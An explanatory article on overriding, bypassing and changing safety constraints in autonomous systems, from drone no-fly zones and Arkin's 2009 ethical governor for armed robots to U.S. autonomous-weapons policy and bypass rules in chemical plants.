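# Overriding safety constraints in autonomous systems: warnings, authorisation and notice of changed rules

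## What safety constraints, blocks and overrides are

A safety constraint is a rule, built into an autonomous system, that forbids or limits some of its actions to prevent harm. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one, such as a survey drone, a self-driving car or an AI program that writes and runs code. For example, many drones carry maps of airspace they may not enter. Chemical plants have automatic trips that shut a process down when the pressure gets too high, and some coding programs do not run certain commands until the user approves them.

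Engineers write safety constraints in advance, for situations they can foresee, so a constraint will eventually stop an action that should have gone ahead. Designers therefore often include an override, but people can use it whether or not they have judged the situation correctly.

### A drone at the edge of a no-fly zone

Suppose a rescue team sends up a drone to look for a missing walker whose phone last connected from a marsh beside a small airfield. The drone stops and hovers at the airfield's boundary because its software contains a no-fly zone there. The provider is the organisation that built the drone and set its rules. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system in use, in this case the crew member holding the controller.

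The drone's constraints include the no-fly zone, a height limit and a minimum battery level for the flight home. All the constraints in force at a given time make up the constraint set. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines a similar concept, a "constraint structure" that records what an agent may perceive, do and change. Under this definition, the structure changes only through explicit approval, so an agent cannot escape its own rules by learning.

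The drone's halt at the boundary is a block, which occurs when a constraint stops an action that the system or its user was about to take. A block may come from a fixed rule, such as a line on a map, or from a classifier, an automatic check that sorts requests or actions into allowed and blocked and sometimes makes mistakes. After a block, the drone hovers and waits. The provider of an AI model may instead arrange a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request.

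The crew have good reason to think the airfield is closed for the day, and they could override the constraint. An override is a human decision to set aside a constraint or a system's decision for one action. The drone crosses the line on this flight, but the constraint applies again on the next. The crew could also bypass the constraint, which means disabling it for a period, whatever actions fall within it. If they switch the zone off for the afternoon, every flight that afternoon is allowed through, including flights nobody had planned at noon. The provider could grant rescue crews an exemption, which is the standing removal of a constraint for identified people or organisations. Or it could redraw the zone for everyone. This would be a constraint change, which alters the constraint set itself and affects everyone who uses the system from then on, most of whom will not know about the missing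 walker.

| Measure | Actions covered | Duration | Whose use it alters | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One | That flight | This crew's | The end of the flight |
| Bypass | All within the period | An afternoon | This crew's | The clock, or someone who restores the rule |
| Exemption | All by the exempt crews | Indefinite | Every registered rescue crew's | The provider's withdrawal of it |
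| Constraint change | All | Indefinite | Everyone's | Another constraint change |

Further down the table, the person who decides knows less about any particular flight. Someone deciding on an override can consider the facts of that one flight, while someone deciding on an exemption has to judge people before anyone knows where they will want to fly.

Engineers in other fields do not always distinguish between these words. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic protection in process plants, defines a bypass as any action or facility that prevents all or part of the protective system from working. It lists "override", "disable", "inhibit" and "muting" among the other names for a bypass. A plant engineer who reports an override may therefore mean a bypass that lasted a week.

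### The same measures in real drones

DJI's products include a close counterpart to each of the four measures. *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, a report from the American pilots' association AOPA, calls DJI the leading producer of small drones. In 2013, DJI introduced geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of mapped areas.

A function in DJI's software development kit unlocks a single zone until someone restarts the aircraft. This is slightly broader than an override, because the aircraft could make more than one flight between restarts. DJI's custom unlock was closer to a bypass. A pilot showed permission from a third party, usually a regulator or the agency managing the site, and DJI then unlocked an area for that pilot's account from a set start time. DJI granted exemptions through its Qualified Entities Program. According to DJI's *QEP*, the program lifted height and location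 limits for verified government and public safety users for at least five years, with no request needed before each mission. One exemption could cover many aircraft. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a template letter for American agencies, asks DJI to unlock every DJI product that the agency owns and operates.

DJI (2025) then changed the constraint, announcing that from 13 January its American no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but doesn't stop the flight. Operators received the change by connecting the app to the internet and pressing "Update" on a pop-up notice. In November DJI (2025) extended the change to its remaining markets worldwide and set the retirement of its unlock request service for early 2026, since pilots don't need unlocks once no zone blocks a flight.

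The main reason DJI gave was the regulators' principle that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. It also listed other benefits, including an end to delays from wrong blocks. A pilot could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and still have to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI called such delays unacceptable for agencies doing lifesaving work, but did not say how many missions it had delayed. It also said the system had always been a tool for education and never for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with AOPA's description of lines that the software formerly stopped drones from crossing.

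Pilots in the new warning zones still need the FAA's authorisation, because the software change did not change the law. The FAA's *Emergency Situations* page describes an expedited approval for which search and rescue flights may be eligible. The hypothetical crew would likewise need both the regulator's authorisation and a drone whose software allows the flight, and they could have one without the other.

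### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is one that no user can lift from within the system. A soft constraint is one that a user can lift after a warning or a further step. The no-fly zone is soft if the drone's controller has a button marked "Enter zone anyway". If the controller has no way to override it, the zone is hard, and the crew can only telephone the provider.

In this sense, the same block can be hard for one person and soft for another. A DJI pilot in the field could not open a restricted zone, but DJI could. Soft blocks also vary in strictness. *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from the drone-software company DroneDeploy, lists four types of DJI zone under the older system: restricted, authorisation, enhanced warning and plain warning. A zone that only sets off an alert blocks nothing, so it is either the softest kind of block or not a block at all.

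Research on automated planning uses "hard" and "soft" differently. In *U-Define* (2026), a study of planning with language models, a hard constraint is a condition that any valid plan must meet, and a soft one is a preference that a plan may sacrifice with some loss of quality. *Structured Authority Injection* (2026) applies this distinction to teams of robots. Its planner never breaks a hard rule, and it gives up a soft one ("avoid the north corridor if possible") only when no assignment of tasks would respect it. Because the software makes that choice, a no-fly zone that was soft in this sense would let the drone cross the airfield without a person's decision whenever the marsh had no other approach. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, sorts constraints by what happens when an action conflicts with them. Hard constraints block or abort the action, soft ones log it or slow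 it down, and "escalation" constraints send it to a human operator for a ruling. Of these, the escalation constraint is closest to a soft constraint that a person can lift.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a constraint should be hard depends on who bears the risk. If a machine refuses an order because it would endanger the person giving it, that person should be able to insist. Their example is a surgeon who judges a risky approach necessary. If the order would endanger the surroundings, the user should have no override, because bystanders cannot consent to the risk. If only the machine is at risk, they allow an override in an emergency. They also let the user insist when the machine objects that an order is illegal or unethical, provided the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it.

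The search drone's no-fly zone falls under two of these headings. It is a legal rule, which the crew could set aside on those terms, but it also protects the pilots of other aircraft, which would rule out an override. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a sequence of checks in which safety comes before norms, so the stricter answer would presumably apply. That is persuasive if there are other aircraft in the zone, but the crew's complaint is that the airfield is closed and there are none to protect. They also accept that machines are sometimes wrong and that people should then be able to reject a refusal. The case for a hard constraint depends heavily on how often machines are wrong, which a position paper cannot settle.

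### Releasing and stopping

So far the crew have only considered ways to let the drone do more, but they may also want it to do less. If a helicopter appears while the drone is searching a permitted hillside, the operator might order the drone down. This order is a stop override, which halts an action the system was permitted to take. A release override lets a blocked action go ahead.

Mistaken stops and mistaken releases usually differ in how much harm they do, because most mistaken stops can be reversed and many mistaken releases cannot. If the helicopter turns out to be far away, the crew have lost a few minutes and can send the drone up again. If they release the drone into the airfield's approach path and a plane is landing after all, any collision cannot be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for how far to automate an action, ranks reversibility above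 its other criteria, including severity and urgency, because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

In process plants, engineers install bypasses that let someone suspend an automatic protection. According to the trade site Instrumentation Tools, an international standard requires the alarms and the manual shutdown to keep working during a bypass, so anyone at the panel can still stop the plant.

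Stopping does little harm only if the system has a safe state to stop in and the task can wait. A drone that cuts its motors on command over a crowd is more dangerous than one that flies on, and a missing walker may die if a search halts for an hour on a cold night.

### When release overrides pay

Whether to allow release overrides depends on how well people tell wrong blocks from right ones. A simple inequality with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff.

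Let p be the share of blocks that are right, C the cost of a wrong block, and H the harm that a right block prevents. Under a hard constraint, every wrong block costs C and nobody can do anything about it. If the provider makes the constraint soft, people lift some share a of the wrong blocks, which saves (1 − p)·a·C per block on average. They also lift some share b of the right ones, which lets through harm of p·b·H. Allow release overrides when the saving is larger:

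(1 − p) · a · C > p · b · H

If p = 0.1, nine blocks in ten delay a harmless flight and the tenth keeps the drone out of an aircraft's way. With C = 1, H = 20 and a = 0.95, the left side is 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855 and the right side is 0.1 × b × 20 = 2b. Overrides are then worthwhile only if b is below 0.4275, meaning that people lift fewer than about 43% of the right blocks. If H is 200, the limit drops to about 4%.

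The constraint is worth having here even though it is wrong nine times in ten, because on average each block prevents harm of 2 and causes a loss of 0.9. If the crew lift blocks without checking them, a and b are equal and cancel, leaving (1 − p)·C > p·H, which is the condition for scrapping the constraint altogether. An override is therefore useful only to the extent that a exceeds b.

Evidence that people can manage this comes from outside robotics. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using a computed risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the inequality's terms, a was above b. These were trained staff departing from a recommendation,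 though, and a hurried rescue crew at a locked boundary might do worse.

Tests of the mechanism alone cannot measure the two numbers. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an approval gate for robots blocked 100% of unapproved high-risk requests, and that all of them went through when the researchers removed the gate. But the researchers drew the approvals at random, which makes a equal to b, and they say they did not evaluate human judgement.

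*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a formal condition related to the drone inequality for a person and an autonomous agent who share control of a machine. Human intervention becomes cost-effective once the person's propensity to override passes a threshold. In the simplest case, that threshold is the human's switching cost divided by the sum of the human's and the agent's switching costs. The drone inequality omits the costs of taking over, such as the mental effort of stepping in, and including them would make overrides somewhat less attractive.

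The inequality also treats p and b as independent, which they probably are not. A crew that has faced nine wrong blocks in a row will give the tenth less thought. H is an average, so many near misses can obscure a rare catastrophe.

### Three questions for any system with constraints

The crew can tell whether a block is right only if the warning includes the reason the drone has stopped. They can check a reason such as "airfield, open until 18:00", whereas "restricted area" gives them little information. Slavkovik and colleagues consider a refusal without reasons meaningless.

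The person allowed to lift a constraint may be the operator, a supervisor or only the provider. An override log records who lifted which constraint, when, for how long and why. Without this log, nobody can estimate p, a or b for the system in use, or say afterwards who accepted the risk.

A crew that overrides a constraint knows it has done so. But when the provider redraws the zone, the next crew and the pilot of a plane coming in to land may still be relying on the old boundary.

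## The responsibility advisor, a 2009 design for armed robots

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a 2009 paper by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposes a responsibility advisor for a robot that can kill. The advisor is software that explains the robot's constraints to the people who send it into battle, shows them which constraints have changed since their training, and handles any request to override one. The researchers built a prototype of part of it.

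The advisor depends on a second program, the ethical governor, which does the blocking. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the governor's design and demonstrates it on a simulated drone.

### How the governor blocks a shot

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Whenever the robot's controller proposes lethal action, the governor tests the proposal against two types of constraint. Forbidding constraints rule an action out and come from the laws of war (the international rules on how armed forces may fight) or the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when to use its weapons). Obligating constraints come from the rules of engagement and require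 the robot to attack certain targets, such as enemy convoys in a marked area.

The robot may fire only if no forbidding constraint applies and at least one obligating constraint does. If F₁ to Fₙ are the forbidding constraints and O₁ to Oₘ the obligating ones, the governor's permission to fire, G, is roughly:

G = not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ)

A shot that breaks no law therefore fails the test if no order calls for it. Arkin and colleagues chose this stricter rule because it helps to assign responsibility, since every permitted shot follows from an order that one person wrote and another accepted. The governor also requires a minimum certainty about what the target is. If a proposed shot passes, the software looks for the combination of weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. It blocks the shot if even that damage would be too great for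 the target's military importance.

In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. A forbidding constraint protects cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a firing position that spared both buildings and allowed the shot, although the shot might have killed the people in the taxi. The researchers invented the weapon data for these runs. They also made what they call a major assumption, that a robot can distinguish fighters from civilians accurately enough.

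Each constraint carries text for people along with logic for the machine. The one that protected the cemetery looked like this, in slightly shortened form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Status | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
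| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

Another field groups constraints by the legal principle behind them, such as proportionality, and sets the order in which the governor applies them. The advisor uses the two descriptions to tell the operator why the robot may not fire. The status field lets planners switch rules on for a particular mission and can also mark a constraint that an operator has overridden.

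The software stores the laws of war in "long-term memory" because they apply to every mission. Rules of engagement for a single mission go into "short-term memory". Two key holders must give permission for any change to the long-term set.

### Five steps before a mission

The prototype advisor takes the operator through five steps before the robot can leave:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. The advisor checks these against a military information network, for which the prototype used a stand-in server.
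2. The operator chooses a mission from a library of missions that a superior has already approved.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain text, and the operator clicks to confirm each one. Case studies from the news follow, with a summary of the event and the laws that applied to it.
4. The advisor shows every prohibition that has changed, or that someone has added, since the operator's training date. The operator confirms these in the same way.
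5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

An operator who does not accept the obligations or the changed prohibitions gets no further.

Step 4 deals with changed rules. Operators learned the full set of prohibitions in training, so the advisor shows them only what differs from that set. This is much more useful than a general notice that the rules have been updated, because the advisor identifies the rules each operator has never seen.

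The prototype's notice of changed rules has two weaknesses. It lists changes since the operator's last training date, so someone who flies every day would see the same changed prohibitions before every mission until they retrained, and would probably stop reading them. The description also mentions only changed and added prohibitions, but removed ones matter just as much. An operator who still believes the robot will refuse to fire near a dam, for example, may watch less carefully there than the new rules require.

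The written design requires that the advisor's users be told of any change to long-term constraints before they use the robot, and that they accept in writing that they understand its consequences. The prototype only has them click a box for each change and type their name once at the end. A written acceptance for each change would take longer but would leave better evidence of what the user had agreed to. Neither method proves that the user understood the rule. A short question about a concrete case would test that better than a signature, but the design doesn't include one.

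Some changes to the constraints could come from the robot's own software, which includes an "ethical adaptor" that can revise the explicit constraints based on past missions. Arkin and colleagues allow this only if no learned change takes effect during a mission and the operator is told about each change, with an explanation, before the next mission.

### Releasing a blocked weapon

Suppose the governor blocks a shot and the operator wants to take it anyway. The design puts several steps in the way.

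The advisor first lists every constraint that the shot would violate. Each comes with an explanation and, if available, an expert's opinion on a similar case. The operator can also ask for the underlying law, and has to acknowledge each violation and check it off separately.

The release then requires two keys, which are coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. Arkin and colleagues adapted this rule from safety principles that American government and industry had drawn up for unmanned systems. The two authorisations must be independent and arrive in the right order, and neither may come from the robot.

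Once both keys are in, the system logs the override and immediately reports it to legal counsel in the American military and at international authorities. The researchers expect operators to be more careful because they know lawyers will hear at once about a possibly illegal use of force. But the report cannot prevent the shot, because the system sends it only after the two people have authorised the release.

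The governor keeps checking constraints after the release. If the shot would still violate a constraint when the operator pulls the trigger, a warning appears and the operator has to pull it a second time. The warning can also include a notice that no order requires the shot.

The second key helps only if the second person judges the case for themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that each key holder independently approves 90% of justified releases and 30% of unjustified ones. Both then approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the justified releases and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the unjustified ones. Of the releases the first person approves, the second key stops 10% of the justified ones and 70% of the unjustified ones. If the superior signs whatever the operator sends, the figures return to 90% and 30%, and the second key adds only a delay. The design guarantees that the two messages are independent,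 but the two judgements probably won't be, because an operator and their immediate superior will often be watching the same video and working towards the same goal.

The case for release overrides comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allowed that a commander might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". But a commander facing one may not have time to read several legal explanations and find a second key holder.

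Arkin and colleagues generally recommend against using the release override, and write that it may be wise to leave it out of the design so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. This advice fits the inequality for the rescue drone, since H could be a massacre here, and agrees with what Slavkovik and colleagues say about risks to bystanders.

The researchers overstate the case when they add that without a release override the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Leaving out the override prevents people from lifting a correct block, but it doesn't help when the governor permits a shot it should have blocked. If the robot mistakes a hospital for a warehouse, no forbidding constraint applies and the governor allows the attack. The researchers also acknowledge that gaps in the constraint set could lead to unethical acts that nobody intended.

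### Stopping a permitted shot

If a shot is wrongly permitted, a single operator can use the stop override immediately from the console, without a second key or an explanation beforehand. The interface should also show the operator which obligations they are neglecting, but the stop takes effect even if they have not read this.

This asymmetry makes sense because a shot can't be taken back. But the architecture allows for robots that defend soldiers under attack, and a mistaken stop could leave those soldiers without cover. Operators can also stop only what they notice in time. In the simulated convoy attack, someone who objected to killing the people in the taxi would have had to see the taxi, realise that the governor had allowed the strike despite the risk to them, and press the stop before the drone released its weapon.

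### One signal for two commands

The design uses a single override signal for both purposes. The final permission to fire is the governor's value XOR the operator's override. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This produces four cases:

| Governor permits firing | Operator overrides | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The robot cannot fire |
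| False | True | True | The operator releases the weapon against the governor's block |
| True | False | True | The robot is obligated to fire |
| True | True | False | The operator stops a permitted shot |

The table is correct at any single moment. But the governor constantly recalculates its value as the situation changes, and the design doesn't specify whether the override signal lasts for one decision or until someone clears it.

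Suppose the signal stays set. The operator stops an attack on a convoy, and the convoy then drives on and parks beside a hospital:

| Moment | Governor | Override signal | Result under XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy on an open road | True | False | Can fire |
| Operator stops the attack | True | True | Cannot fire |
| Convoy parks beside the hospital | False | True | Can fire |

The governor now forbids the shot, and the operator has tried to forbid it too, but the two refusals cancel out and the weapon can fire. One person, acting in an instant to stop the shot, has authorised it without the second key, the explanations or the report. If a human pulls the trigger, the warning before firing might still alert them to the error. The warning would help less if the controller attacked identified enemies by default, as the one in the governor's simulations did.

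The opposite case is less dangerous but still confusing. Two people release a blocked weapon, and the target then moves to a place where the governor permits the shot. The governor's value and the override are now both true, so the weapon locks even though both people and the governor permit it to fire.

Timing causes a further problem even if the signal lasts only a moment. An operator might press the override to stop a permitted shot just as the governor withdraws its permission. The press would then release the weapon, unless the software first checks the governor's latest value and requires a second key.

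Two separate commands would be safer. If R is a release that needs two people and S is a stop that needs one, the rule could be:

Final permission = (G or R) and not S

While the stop, S, is set, the robot cannot fire, whatever the values of G and R. When the convoy parks beside the hospital, G becomes false and the weapon stays locked. The software should store the stop on the robot until someone deliberately clears it, because otherwise a lost radio link could cancel it.

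Even with separate commands, if R stays set after the first shot, it permits every later shot too, which makes it a bypass. Within a single engagement, R would also permit violations nobody had reviewed. For example, two people might release a shot at a cemetery wall, and an ambulance might then pull up next to the target. It would be better to release only the constraints they checked off, by switching off each one's status field for that target. The ambulance would then trigger a constraint that was still active, and the governor would block the shot again.

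Parts of the paper are closer to this better design. In the text, the operator removes constraints individually, and a stop sets the permission to false, which is safer than flipping it. The XOR rule includes neither idea. Anyone building the system would have to choose between the text and the table, and the text is the better guide.

### What the feasibility test measured

Arkin and colleagues tested whether the advisor told users about all the obligations and prohibitions of a mission. In two scenarios, an experimenter played a naive user who tried to log on and carry out a mission.

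The first recreated an event from 2006, in which Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly told the user that the mission obliged them to fire on such targets but prohibited firing near cultural property. The second came from video footage of an American Apache helicopter attacking three men who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and then received an instruction to kill the wounded man. For a similar mission with a drone, the advisor correctly told the user about their obligations towards prisoners and under the laws of war.

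The test shows that the software could retrieve the right text and display it. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the only user was an experimenter pretending not to know the system. Nobody measured whether users read the text, understood it or made different decisions because of it. The test covered only advice before a mission, not the two keys or the warning at the trigger.

The researchers wrote that experiments were under way to test whether users with the advisor follow the laws of war and rules of engagement more closely than users without it. They do not appear to have published any results, and no later user study of the advisor has been found, so the effect of its warnings on real operators is unknown.

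### Whether acceptance settles responsibility

The advisor is mainly meant to make clear who is responsible if the robot does something terrible. Arkin and colleagues claim, disagreeing with two philosophers, that this problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage.

Robert Sparrow argues that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because the rules of just conduct in war require someone to be responsible for a possible war crime. An army could blame the commanding officer, but Sparrow thinks that would be unjust to both the officer and the victims.

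In a related argument, Andreas Matthias says it is unfair to hold the operator of a machine that learns responsible for what it does, because the operator can't predict its behaviour, even in principle. Nobody else seems to be responsible either, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

The researchers answer Sparrow by pointing out that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun system, and that most people don't consider these unethical. They also argue that a robot with the laws of war built into it is less likely to produce the crimes that worry him. Finally, they think the advisor can make clear who is responsible, since the people who write the constraints, translate them into code, approve the mission and launch the robot each accept responsibility for their part.

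The designers reply to Matthias that their constraints are explicit rules, which people can read and correct. They exclude opaque forms of machine learning from the ethical components and tell the operator about any change before the mission. Matthias accepts that people can check and correct a machine's stored rules if the machine represents them as symbols.

The reply to Matthias works for the constraints but not for the whole robot. The governor's decisions depend on whether a target is a soldier or a civilian, and a perception system outside the ethical components makes that classification. If that system relies on machine learning, as most computer vision now does, the responsibility gap returns. An operator could read and sign every prohibition and still be unable to foresee that the robot would mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle.

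The reply to Sparrow has a similar limit. A signature establishes who agreed to take the blame, but Sparrow objects that blaming this person may be unfair, and signing doesn't give them any more control over the robot. Soldiers may also have little choice about signing when a superior has already approved the mission. The comparison with cruise missiles doesn't help much, because a person usually picks the missile's target.

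Explicit acceptance of responsibility is most convincing for the release override, which the researchers would prefer to leave out. Two people who have read that a shot violates the protection of hospitals, checked a box to confirm it and fired anyway are plainly responsible for the result. The researchers similarly write that an override turns the robot from an autonomous machine into an extension of the soldier. When the robot makes an unforeseen mistake under its normal rules, the signatures do much less to establish who is responsible. The researchers concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

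### What American policy requires now

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

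The directive requires the interface to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commanders intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive also defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators have a stop override that lets them end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Some of these weapons, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles, can skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons need before development and again before use.

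The directive has no counterpart to the two-key release. It does allow the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive its senior review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver applies to a whole weapon system, so it has much wider effects than the release of a single shot.

The directive relies on testing and training to handle changes to a weapon. Engineers must check that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features, and a substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets can require a new senior review. The armed services must certify that operators have had training and review that training periodically. But the directive doesn't require anything like step 4 of the advisor, which shows each operator the rules that have changed since they trained.

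Critics have focused on the phrase about appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new directive kept the 2012 wording instead of clarifying it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, the phrase still has no formal definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

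Just Security also describes armed drones from the company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. This constraint is partly operating procedure, so an army could presumably relax it by issuing new orders, without changing the drone.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a memorandum on military AI that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability within the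 military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The advisor's design, by contrast, called for overrides to be reported to international authorities.

Congress may add firmer rules through a defence bill that is still in draft. A Senate committee approved the draft in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require a way to intervene in or end an attack and a fail-safe for manual control. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records could show how often a weapon chose targets badly, which is part of the information an override log would need.

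A recent survey suggests that military AI projects do not reliably follow written policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

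## Bypassing protective functions in process plants

Staff at refineries and chemical plants routinely switch off safety constraints. Technicians do it to repair sensors and operators do it to start units, so the industry has detailed rules about who may do it, for how long, and what they must record. In 2008, two workers died at a plant in West Virginia after staff had circumvented such rules.

### How a protective function works

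The constraint is a safety instrumented function, in which a sensor measures something such as pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch acts if the reading passes that limit. For example, if the level in a tank gets too high, the function automatically closes the valve on the filling line. Engineers often call such a function an interlock, particularly when it keeps a valve shut until conditions are safe.

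According to ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, each protective function responds to one defined hazard and provides a specified degree of risk reduction. A function with a risk reduction factor of 100 fails one in every 100 times the plant needs it. The engineers who review the plant's hazards rely on that figure when they decide whether to add more protection. Disabling the function therefore invalidates their conclusion, usually without their knowledge.

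### Why plants disable their own protection

A protective function may go unused for years, and nobody will notice a stuck valve or a dead sensor in the meantime. Plants therefore run periodic checks for hidden faults, called proof tests. A technician who simulates high pressure to test a sensor will shut the plant down unless someone disables the function first. Repairs cause the same problem, because the logic unit may treat a disconnected sensor as an emergency.

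Start-up is harder to manage. A function that stops a pump when the flow is too low would never let the pump start, since there is no flow until the pump runs. Instrumentation Tools calls a bypass for this purpose a start-up override, and one for repair or testing a maintenance override. It advises more care in the risk analysis for start-up.

Engineers often bypass a protective function during start-up by "forcing", which means fixing a value in the controller so that the logic unit receives an acceptable reading regardless of the actual process conditions. IEC 61511, the IEC's standard for these systems, allows forcing while the protective system is in service only if procedures and access security support it. The plant must also announce the forcing or have it trigger an alarm. Instrumentation Tools prefers a start-up bypass built into the logic, which is easier to trace and record.

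### One bypass from request to removal

Suppose a reactor's pressure sensor has become unreliable, and a technician needs a day to replace it while the reactor keeps running. The sensor is part of a function that cuts off the reactor's feed when the pressure is too high. IEC 61511 sets out what the plant must do, and Chevron's company standard *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) turns similar requirements into a working procedure.

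Under Chevron's standard, the crew must first consider alternatives, which might include waiting for the next planned shutdown. If they still need the bypass, they must have a work permit or equivalent document that states how long the bypass may last and carries the authorising signatures. The standard doesn't fix the number of signatures, so it is looser than Arkin and colleagues' design, which requires two keys.

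Clause 16.2.4 of IEC 61511 allows the plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis, done before anyone turns the switch, has found that "compensating measures" are in place and reduce the risk enough. Chevron also limits the crew to the smallest possible number of bypasses in a system at once, and forbids bypassing a protection to keep up production during abnormal conditions. Operators who see the pressure climbing and suspect a faulty sensor therefore may not disable the trip to save the batch. In effect, the company makes the constraint hard when people are most tempted to lift it, although someone with the key could still do so.

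The crew then arranges substitute protection. If no other device can detect the high pressure and respond to it, Chevron requires a qualified person to watch continuously and be able to provide the same level of protection by hand. IEC 61511 requires operators to know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last.

Clause 16.2.7 requires authorisation, indication and a log entry for every bypass. Keys or passwords should prevent unauthorised use. At Chevron the crew marks the bypass with a tag or an electronic flag and enters it in a register in the control centre, where anyone in the room can read it. The outgoing shift must tell the incoming one about it. Once the new sensor is in, someone must confirm that the function works again. The company keeps the record for at least six months, or longer if the law or its own policy requires.

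Chevron exempts some sensor maintenance and testing from the whole standard. The exemption applies only if the bypass lasts no more than 30 minutes, no other bypass is active in the same area, system or piece of equipment, the technician and control room stay in constant contact, and a documented test procedure exists. This saves a good deal of paperwork on routine tests, but those bypasses may be missing from the register.

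### What happens after 72 hours

If a protective function stays bypassed for more than 72 hours, Chevron's standard requires the plant to handle the bypass under "management of change", the procedure for altering the plant itself. The standard gives no reason for the 72-hour limit.

Let d be the number of dangerous pressure rises per year, q the chance that the function fails when one occurs, s the chance that the substitute fails, and f the share of the year spent in bypass. The expected number of accidents per year is:

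d × [(1 − f) × q + f × s]

Suppose a dangerous rise happens once in ten years (d = 0.1) and the protective function fails one time in 100 (q = 0.01). The value of s is 1 with no substitute and 0.1 with a person who catches nine emergencies in ten.

| Time in bypass each year | Years between accidents, no substitute | Years between accidents, with a person watching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
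| 72 hours | About 550 | About 930 |
| 30 days | About 110 | About 575 |
| All year | 10 | 100 |

Three unprotected days raise the average risk for the year by about 80%. Having a person watch the process removes most of that increase, but if the bypass becomes permanent, the plant is ten times as dangerous as its designers intended, even with someone watching. The calculation assumes that emergencies are no more common during a bypass than at other times, which is too optimistic for a start-up.

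The figure for the person is roughly the most risk reduction that a basic alarm can be credited with. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, classes an alarm that relies on an operator's response as low-integrity if it cuts risk by a factor of up to 10. For a larger factor, the alarm and the operator have to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems. The guidance is about permanent alarms, but a person standing in for a bypassed device is unlikely to do better. Chevron's demand for "the same level of protection" is therefore hard to meet when the device cut risk by a factor of 100.

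Management of change brings in people who were not involved in the original bypass. Under the American rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024), the company must settle several matters before any change:

- its technical basis
- its effects on safety and health
- any revisions to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorise it

The company must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up.

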